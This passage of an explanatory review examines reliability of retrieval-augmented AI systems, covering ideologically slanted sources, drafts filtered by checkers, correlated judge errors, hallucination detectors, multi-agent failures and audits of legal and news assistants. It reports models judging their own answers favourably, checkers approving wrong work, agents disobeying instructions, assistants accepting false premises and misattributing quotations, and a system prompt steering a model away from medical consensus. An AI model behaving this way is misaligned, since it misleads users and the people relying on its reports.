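A collection of documents can also favor a point of view. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, studied academic articles on COVID-19, some of which promoted treatments that health authorities had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. They identified groups of words that tend to occur together, and linguists interpreted these groups as six types of discourse. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with and without passages from articles of the matching type. None of these was a leading model in 2026.

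The answers resembled the source articles more when the models had the passages. For articles that endorsed the disputed treatments, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87, where 1 is the maximum. It barely changed for two of the six types. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret. Some increase was almost guaranteed because the models were instructed to use only the supplied passages, and an answer can resemble an article by reporting its claims without accepting them. A comparison with neutral articles on the same treatments would have separated the effect of the slant from that of the subject. The text is also inconsistent with the table of statistical tests about which differences are significant.

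Asked about hydroxychloroquine combined with azithromycin, Gemini 2.0 Flash without any retrieved articles explained that rigorous trials had found no benefit. Salari and colleagues then used a prompt that described one of the discourses and told the model to reflect it. Again without retrieved articles, Gemini called the combination promising and possibly effective. In this one example, an instruction was enough to reverse an answer that came from training and matched the medical consensus. Deployers can use such instructions to keep an assistant to approved guidance, but a badly chosen one can spread an error that the model would not have made on its own.

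In a follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) examined temperature, another setting that deployers can often change. Temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is. The system divides every token's score by T before converting the scores into probabilities. If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1 and 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5. Answers resembled the ideological articles most at moderate temperatures and less at low ones. Lowering the temperature might therefore weaken the influence of a slanted collection somewhat, but the shop would still have to decide which articles belong in it.

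## Experiments on checkers, filters and several models working together

Documents, instructions and temperature affect the draft a model writes. Once drafts are finished, a deployer can also generate several and keep the best, block bad ones, or have other models criticise them. The results depend on how often the model writes an acceptable draft, how well the checker recognises one, and whether the model and the checker make mistakes on the same questions.

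### Choosing among drafts and blocking bad ones

Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer to a hard question 2% of the time. Ten independent drafts then have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one acceptable answer, and 100 drafts have about an 87% chance. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates several drafts and a checker chooses one, so the method only helps if the checker can pick out an acceptable draft.

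Filters work on easier questions too. Say 10% of the shop's drafts are bad, and a filter stops 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 20 bad ones and 855 good ones get through, so 2.3% of released answers are bad. The filter also blocks 45 good answers, more than a third of everything it stops. It needs the whole draft to work properly. If customers see the text as the model generates it, a filter can only cut the answer off midway, as screening by the Chinese developer Moonshot sometimes does.

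The share of released answers that are bad also depends on the share that were bad before filtering. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a deployed financial service that used retrieval. From a partial inspection of 2,265 answers, the researchers estimated that 21.9% contained hallucinations, meaning claims the model made up or got wrong. At that rate, 5.6% of the answers released by the shop's filter would be bad, instead of 2.3%.

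On the hard question, the same filter does much worse. It passes 95% of the acceptable drafts, which are 2% of the total, and 20% of the rest. If the system keeps drawing drafts until the filter accepts one, the accepted draft is acceptable with probability

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 8.8%

More drafts can't raise this limit, because each new draft gives the filter another chance to accept a bad one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the improvement over a single draft the verifier gain, which is 6.8 percentage points here. They tested the formula on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question, and it predicted the actual gains well.

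An answer that passes a checker only after many failed attempts is especially doubtful, because the failures suggest that the question is too hard for the model. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematical answers that a checker had accepted. A larger share were wrong when the model had needed more attempts, and models acting as judges underestimated this share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a similar 2024 result for computer programs checked by automatic tests, where the best number of attempts was often small.

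A system without a checker can generate several drafts and choose the most common answer, a method called voting. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) finds that voting yields most of its benefit within a few dozen drafts, and that further drafts can lower accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Without the shop's policy page, its model would nearly always choose "30 days" by this method.

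### What happens when the errors coincide

The 18% figure assumes that each draft independently has a 2% chance of being acceptable. But 2% may be an average over questions of very different difficulty. If the model gives an acceptable answer 20% of the time on a tenth of the questions and never on the others, ten drafts will include an acceptable answer only 8.9% of the time.

Shared errors also weaken the filter. Suppose the filter is a second model that learned many of the same things, including the 30-day period, and that half of the bad drafts contain mistakes both models make. The filter stops only 20% of the drafts with shared mistakes but still stops 80% of the other bad drafts, so half of all bad drafts get through. The share of released answers that are bad rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. On the hard question, the chance that an accepted draft is acceptable falls from 8.8% to 3.7%. A deployer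 who had tested the filter on mistakes from an unrelated model would not have noticed the problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answer wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

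Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for deployers, because the obvious choice of checker is another strong model.

Some of this agreement probably has nothing to do with how the models were built. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. If the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both answer correctly can also appear to share an error. Answering exam questions from memory is also a different task from checking an answer with the policy page in context.

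Lu and colleagues tested how well 37 open-weight models check answers, using nine sets of tasks ranging from sudoku to social science. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Newer models may gain little from a separate self-check because they already check as they write. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most from checking, perhaps because a checker can retrace the steps. A checker can't confirm the shop's return period that way, so it needs the policy.

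### Panels of judges

If one checker misses a mistake, a panel might outvote it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences, and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to the job of a checker that compares an answer with a document. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

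9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

As more judges are added at the same correlation, the result approaches a ceiling of 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%.

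These sentences were hard to classify, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. A deployer also can't know in advance which judge will be best. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that compare pairs of answers. Its ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' results. A checker from another family probably shares fewer of the model's mistakes, but still a good many.

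### Models that judge and correct themselves

The most convenient checker is the model that wrote the answer, but it may favour its own output over that of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists this self-preference among several known biases of model judges, along with favouring an answer because of its length or its place in the order.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds another control by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If these rates were 40% and 35%, only five percentage points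 would come from self-preference, and the rest would come from the judge's general difficulty with hard questions. A deployer would then gain little by replacing the judge with an equally capable model that did not write the answers.

A system can also ask the model to review and correct its answer. In 2023, researchers reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Some earlier successes had relied on access to the right answers, which a deployed system doesn't have.

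Newer results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains with and without outside sources, though the gains were steadier with them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors on mathematical problems, while a much stronger DeepSeek model corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that the errors strong models still make are deeper and harder to fix. That may be true, but DeepSeek solved 94% of its 500 problems, so it made about 30 errors and corrected about five, which is too few to establish the difference.

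*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested corrected an error more readily when it appeared to come from someone else than when it was in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text reduced this gap by 89.3% on average, so the models were able to make the corrections but usually didn't start. The paper also examined several training datasets for models not trained for reasoning, and the typical example contained no self-correction. Models trained for reasoning often produce a word like "Wait" on their own.

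Better self-correction still can't supply a missing fact, such as the shop's new return period, unless the second pass includes the policy page.

### Detectors of ungrounded answers

A grounding detector checks whether the retrieved documents support a draft answer, and flags the answer if they don't. Recall is the share of ungrounded answers the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are ungrounded. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors, including a small model trained for the task and a general model given only a prompt.

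| Test set | Trained Mistral 7B: precision | Trained Mistral 7B: recall | Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet: precision | Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 99.9% | 99.3% | 78.3% | 87.2% |
| RAGTruth | 64.4% | 70.0% | 48.2% | 85.6% |
| TRIVIA+ | 58.1% | 77.2% | 60.1% | 82.1% |

The errors in HaluEval came from a model told to write wrong answers, while those in the other two sets arose naturally. Deliberate errors evidently look different, and the trained detector learned to spot them almost perfectly. A deployer therefore needs to know what kind of errors a detector's advertised accuracy refers to.

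About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are ungrounded. At that rate, the prompted detector flags nearly half of all answers, including roughly 29% of the grounded ones, and about 12% of the answers it passes are still ungrounded. Both detectors had lower F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on long documents. The prompted detector's F1 fell from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. These detectors used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

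People found the task hard too. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, and Chen and colleagues combined up to six opinions on each sentence. They also tested a prompted detector against labels from a language model. Its F1 was 0.93 against those labels but 0.69 against the human ones, probably because the detector and the language model made many of the same mistakes. A team that uses a model to grade its checker could easily get a similarly inflated score.

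*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a stronger detector, trained on examples from RAGTruth. It flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers with a precision of 80.8% and a recall of 78.5%, so it stopped about 740 ungrounded answers and 176 good ones, and missed about 200 ungrounded ones. Its performance is close to that of the shop's imaginary filter, with a somewhat higher rate of false alarms. In a service where 10% of drafts are ungrounded, the same error rates would mean that 2.6% of released answers were still ungrounded. However, the figures come from the best of five training runs, and the training examples resembled the test, so performance on a shop's own documents could well be lower. Even a perfect grounding detector would pass an answer of 30 days if the retriever had supplied the expired page.

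### When models divide the work

Some systems split a task among several models that plan, carry out and check the work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 types of failure in these systems, sorted into three groups. The researchers identified them by analysing 150 traces, which are complete records of a system's runs, with expert annotators, whose agreement was high (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They then built an automatic annotator from a language model, and their full collection has 1,642 traces from seven systems.

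| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | An agent doesn't ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | A checker approves a wrong result (9.1%); the system stops too early (6.2%) |

More than three-quarters of the failures arose outside the checking stage. A better checker might have caught some of their consequences, but it wouldn't have produced the missing work. Redesigning ChatDev, in which models play the staff of a software company, raised its completion rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 40.6%, a large improvement, though it still failed most of the time. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* also notes that multi-agent systems often make only minimal gains on popular benchmarks, so a deployer should first check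 whether one model can do the job. The study covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer models may follow instructions and coordinate better.

The mix of failures depends on the system's design. In Cemri's data, ignoring another agent's input accounted for only 1.9% of failures. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where a model could consult a stronger one, ignored input and incorrect verification were the two dominant errors. Ignored advice was much more common on software repairs than on the τ²-bench benchmark. Adding a stronger model therefore doesn't help much if the weaker one writes the final answer and disregards the advice.

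*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) proposes moving record-keeping, stopping and verification out of the language model and into ordinary code. It claims that this eliminates the categories behind two-thirds of failures, but its percentages are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence. Code can ensure that a check runs and that the system stops, but whether the check gives the right verdict depends on whether its rule can be written down exactly.

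### What ordinary software can guarantee

Output format is a rule of this kind. Before the model picks each token, software can set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescale the others. The shop could use this to make every draft contain a field called "days" with a whole number in it, provided the length limit leaves room for the draft to finish. Format errors can be a serious problem in systems that pass text between components. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. Format errors caused 53% of its failures on a broad knowledge test and 57% on mathematics, although the researchers had picked AgentVerse as an extreme case.

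An answer in a valid format can still contain the wrong number. Suppose the correct answer is 14, but the model gives 30 a probability of 54%, 14 a probability of 36%, and tokens the format forbids the remaining 10%. Removing the forbidden tokens and rescaling gives 30 a probability of 60% and 14 a probability of 40%, so the wrong answer is still 1.5 times as likely as the correct one. A format that requires a number also prevents the model from abstaining, unless the designer includes a value that means "unknown".

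Access rights are a stronger guarantee because code enforces them without the model, and calculations fall somewhere in between. If the model passes a delivery date of 3 June to correct code, the code will reliably add 14 days and return 17 June as the last day for returns. But if the model passes the order date by mistake, the code will add 14 days to that and return the wrong deadline. The shop can avoid this by having the code take the delivery date directly from the order database.

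The strictest option is a closed list of answers. The shop writes 40 answers, its lawyers approve them, and the model outputs only a number from 1 to 40. Code then prints the matching text. The system can't return anything else, so it can't invent a discount or promise a refund that nobody approved. When the return period changes, the shop edits one answer, and the system uses the new text from then on.

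The model may still choose the wrong answer from the list. "Yes, you can return them within 14 days" is true for unworn shoes and false for worn ones, and the lawyers approved the sentence without knowing who would receive it. Suppose the list covers 700 of 1,000 questions, and the model picks the right answer for 95% of those. For the other 300, it should choose an answer that refers the customer to a person, and it does so 90% of the time. Customers receive 665 right answers, 270 referrals and 65 wrong answers. Excluding referrals, 8.9% of the answers are wrong, compared with 2.3% for the filtered free-text system in the earlier example. Different numbers could easily reverse the comparison. A closed list limits what an error can contain, but it does not by itself make errors rarer.

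The closed list also limits what the assistant can do. If the right answer depends on ten kinds of product, four ways of paying and three conditions of the goods, there are 120 combinations, and 40 texts can't give a specific answer to each. The shop can write more texts, but a longer list costs more to approve and gives the model more similar options to confuse. The restriction is probably worthwhile for questions about deadlines or refunds, where an invented promise could be expensive, but for a question about how to clean suede it would remove most of the reason for using a language model. The shop could use the closed list for the first kind of question and free text for the second, but it would need a router to tell them apart, and the router could send a refund question to free text by mistake.

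## Audits of products that answer from retrieved sources

In the experiments described so far, researchers could change the model, the documents or the checker while keeping the other two fixed. A lawyer who subscribes to a research tool, or a reader who asks a chatbot about the news, gets a finished product and can see little of how it works. An outsider who wants to know how reliable the product is has to audit it by asking a fixed list of questions as a customer would, recording the answers, and having people who know the subject grade them.

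Suppose a consumer group audits the shop's assistant, and one answer gives a return period of 30 days. The auditors know from the shop's published terms that this is wrong, but not why. The retriever may have missed the current policy page or returned the expired one, or the model may have failed to use a correct page. If the assistant links to its source, a link to the expired page suggests a problem with the index, while a link to the current page suggests that the model used it incorrectly. The auditors still can't confirm either explanation by changing one component and asking again, and the shop may change the product during the audit.

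However, an audit measures the whole system that customers rely on, including every filter and instruction its maker added.

### Two hundred legal questions

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the most careful audit of this kind, tested three legal research products from the two companies that have long dominated the American market. LexisNexis sells Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of practical guides by the company's own lawyers. All three use RAG. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG brought hallucinations down "to nearly zero".

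The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running them (with one exception). Preregistration stops researchers from trying hundreds of questions and reporting only the ones the product answered badly. They reworded a few questions during the test, and the results were much the same without those.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
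| General legal research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels was theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular court opinion |

They pasted every question into each product by hand, since LexisNexis's terms forbid automated access, and graded the answers by hand too.

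Graders marked an answer correct if it was true and relevant, and incorrect if it contained any false statement. For correct answers, they also checked the citations. For example, a product might be asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, is correct and grounded. "Yes" with a citation of *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. "Yes" without a citation is correct but ungrounded.

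Magesh and colleagues called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it was ungrounded or the tool declined to answer. Their definition of "grounded" is stricter than the usual technical one because the source must be applicable law, not just a document the retriever supplied. By their rules, an answer of 30 days that linked to the shop's expired page would be a hallucination.

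LexisNexis used "hallucination-free" in a much narrower sense. The company's software checks that a linked citation leads to a real document, which ordinary code can do reliably. This check doesn't establish that the document supports the sentence. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer would also have hallucination-free citations in this sense.

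### What the tools got right and wrong

The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | over 17% | nearly half |

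A hallucination rate alone isn't enough to tell a good tool from one that rarely answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than four questions in ten, and nearly half of those answers contained hallucinations. Subtracting hallucinated answers from accurate ones leaves 48 per hundred questions for Lexis+ AI, 9 for Westlaw and about 2 for Ask Practical Law AI.

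With 202 questions, chance alone could move these rates by five to seven percentage points in either direction. Grading adds some uncertainty. A fourth person, working only from the written rules, relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time. That is good agreement for legal questions, but roughly one label in seven depended on who graded the answer. Neither source of uncertainty is large enough to make the claim of near-zero hallucinations plausible.

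The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, which answered from memory without documents. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. When incomplete answers were excluded, the advantage shrank, and neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4. So part of their improvement came from answering fewer questions, though the improvement is still worth having.

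The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, but nobody outside the company knew which version, which instructions it received or what else the system did to its answers. The researchers also told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This was meant to make its answers comparable with the products', but it was close to telling the model to guess.

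### Tracing errors to retrieval or reasoning

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, but not which passages the model had received. Magesh and colleagues compared these lists with the answers to make an informed guess at what had gone wrong. Some answers went wrong for more than one reason, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
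|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned badly from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes in criminal cases, and relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding term with a different meaning. Retrieval by similarity is prone to this kind of error. When given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was really about negligence. Unlike a lawyer, the system apparently searched before working out what the question was about.

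Legal research tools can also cite sources that no longer apply, like the shop's expired page. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case as current law and cited, in support, the later case that had overturned it. Both cases were real, and the link worked. A grounding check that only looked for the rule somewhere in the cited text might well have passed this answer, since a court normally describes a rule before rejecting it.

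Westlaw's errors differed in that the retrieved documents often seemed relevant, but the model's answers misstated their contents. One answer stated that a federal court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the passage described an announcement by the defendant. Several times, the model's output stated the opposite of what a court had decided. Another error was a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court cannot do.

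Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate shows how much of the difference between the tools was due to retrieval. Failed searches contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 7% of Westlaw's. Inapplicable sources contributed in about 6% and 8%, and bad reasoning in 5% and 20%. The two tools' retrieval therefore failed about equally often, and nearly all of Westlaw's extra hallucinations involved how the model reasoned about the documents. The numbers are small (bad reasoning affected about 10 of Lexis+ AI's answers and 41 of Westlaw's), and the researchers inferred the causes. Still, the results suggest that a better search engine would have fixed the smaller part of Westlaw's problem.

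Answer length explains some of the remaining difference. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more room for errors. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same rate of errors per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained an error instead of 21%, which covers somewhat less than half of the gap to Westlaw's 44%. A deployer can ask for shorter answers with one line of instructions, and shorter answers are also quicker to check.

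One of Westlaw's failures may have come from a safeguard against citing overruled cases, which Westlaw marks with a red flag. The researchers never saw the tool cite a flagged case, but it repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. They suspect that the system wrote the sentence first, then added citations and suppressed the flagged ones. If so, the filter kept the overruled rule but removed the citation that would have alerted readers, making the claims most likely to be wrong the hardest to check. A filter that blocked the whole sentence would have been safer.

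*AI on Trial* (Stanford HAI, 2024), a summary for general readers, argues that citing a real source that doesn't support a claim may be worse than citing an invented case. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, but to catch a misgrounded answer, a lawyer has to read and understand the case, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

### Objections, a second round and newer products

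The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Ask Practical Law AI, which critics said was the wrong product. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported the objections in detail. The executive had said "nearly zero" about the Westlaw tool. Ask Practical Law AI had also accepted the premise of a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, although she had joined the majority. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, gave Westlaw's tool the same question, and it corrected the mistake.

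The objection was fair, but the researchers had asked Thomson Reuters for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and the company had refused. It granted access after the criticism, and they ran all the questions again. LawNext's *In redo of its study, Stanford finds Westlaw's AI hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated more than the product they had tested first. It also gave accurate answers more than twice as often. One good answer to the Ginsburg question had been poor evidence of how often the tool would hallucinate or answer accurately.

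Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to a report that Practice Source republished. LexisNexis likewise said that its own analysis found far fewer hallucinations. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since both companies had used "hallucination" mainly for invented cases or citations. Another part is about the questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and say that their rates don't estimate how often an ordinary query goes wrong. A tool could be right on 90% of everyday questions and 42% of theirs. But only the companies know what their customers ask, so an outsider can't check the 90%, whereas anyone can dispute the grading of the answers that the researchers released. (They held back a random half of the data so that developers couldn't train on the whole test.)

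The age of the results is a more serious limitation. LexisNexis released a new version of its system in late April 2024, just after the researchers had finished testing the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study predates both LexisNexis's Protégé and the August 2025 version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. The error rates therefore shouldn't be quoted as those of products on sale in 2026. The types of error may have persisted even if the rates have changed, since a US appeals court found false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, although the cases the brief cited were real.

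### News assistants in fourteen languages

Many more people use free assistants that search the open web than paid legal research tools with curated libraries. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited four of these assistants for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and their journalists graded 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising by the assistant.

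Of all the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the average issue rates considerably. For the other three assistants combined, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. Gemini was much worse at showing where its answers came from, but all four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%, so choosing one for its citations would not have given a user more accurate news.

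In the journalists' examples, as in the controlled experiments, models sometimes followed a bad document and sometimes disregarded a good one. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope, but said in the same answer that he had died on 21 April. Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Gemini may have fallen back on older training data, but an audit can't confirm this.

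Answers were worst on questions about fast-moving events. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. For a death toll that changes by the hour, the best answer would often have been that the figure was still uncertain.

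The exact percentages deserve some caution. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add and which may have made good sourcing harder. Graders also had to judge which problems were "significant", and they worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome. The EBU wants regulators to act and publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. None of this explains away errors such as naming a dead pope as the current one, but a different panel could have arrived at a figure well above or below 45%.

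### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results over six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, which is too large a drop to be chance. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size. Sourcing improved for Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity, which each ended up with sourcing problems in 10% to 15% of answers, while Gemini stayed at about 47%.

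The methods differed slightly between the rounds. The first also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate how much the technology improved. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, so some of its changes probably came from the system around the model or from updates that kept the model's name, but an audit can't show which.

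The second-round models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old by 2026 standards, so the figures need updating, like those for the legal tools. In the EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters said they were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Repeated studies would suit these products much better than a single large one, because providers can replace the model, the search index or the instructions at any time.

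### Do citations support the sentences they follow?

A citation is useful only if the cited page contains the claim. On sourcing, the EBU study asked the journalists whether the source the assistant provided supported the claims in its answer. The 31% of answers with significant sourcing problems includes those with unsupported claims, no sources, or attributions that nobody could verify, so at most 31% of answers had citations that seriously failed to support them.

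One of the two citations in ChatGPT's answer about the pope led to the Wikipedia page of Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question. The page had nothing to do with the pope, but to a reader who didn't click the link, the sentence looked as well sourced as any other. The prompt had asked for Yle sources, and ChatGPT had evidently found a page with "Yle" in the title.

Direct quotations allow a stricter test because their exact words should appear in the source. Of 1,053 answers with quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three faulty quotations. Two appeared nowhere in the cited articles. The third put quotation marks around a paraphrase of a union leader's words, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".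 Other quotations were accurate but attributed to the wrong speaker.

A deployer could largely solve this problem without a better model. Ordinary code can search the cited page for the quoted words and, if they are missing, remove the quotation marks or the whole sentence. This check would have caught all three of Perplexity's quotations. It would not catch a real quotation attributed to the wrong person, and translated quotations would need a different check. Paraphrased claims are harder to check because a person or a program has to judge whether the source means the same thing, and the grounding detectors that do this make many mistakes.

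Other audits count which sources an assistant cites, without testing whether they support the answer. The UK think tank IPPR collected more than 2,500 links from the answers of four AI tools to 100 news questions in October and November 2025. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports that an average of 34% of each tool's links to news outlets went to a single outlet:

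| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Share of links to news outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% |

Gemini and ChatGPT didn't cite the BBC at all. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, and at the time publishers could opt out of Gemini but not out of AI Overviews without losing visibility in Google's search results. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Google's two products answered from different news outlets, and access rules and contracts are a more likely explanation than anything in the models. IPPR didn't show that the deals caused the pattern, and Gemini also favoured The Guardian. But a company that builds on an assistant with built-in web search accepts sources it didn't choose, and IPPR warns that the selection can change overnight.

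### Faithful to a joke

AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google shows with its search results, produced the best-known example of an answer that was grounded but false. In 2024, the feature advised people to put glue on pizza, based on a joke from an internet forum. The retriever had found a page on the right subject and the model had passed on its contents, so the answer would have passed a check that only compared it with its source.

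Benchmarks such as Google's FACTS Grounding grade how closely a model's answer follows a supplied document, so they can't predict this kind of error. If the retriever supplied the joke, a model with a perfect score would be more likely to repeat it than a model that sometimes relied on its own knowledge.

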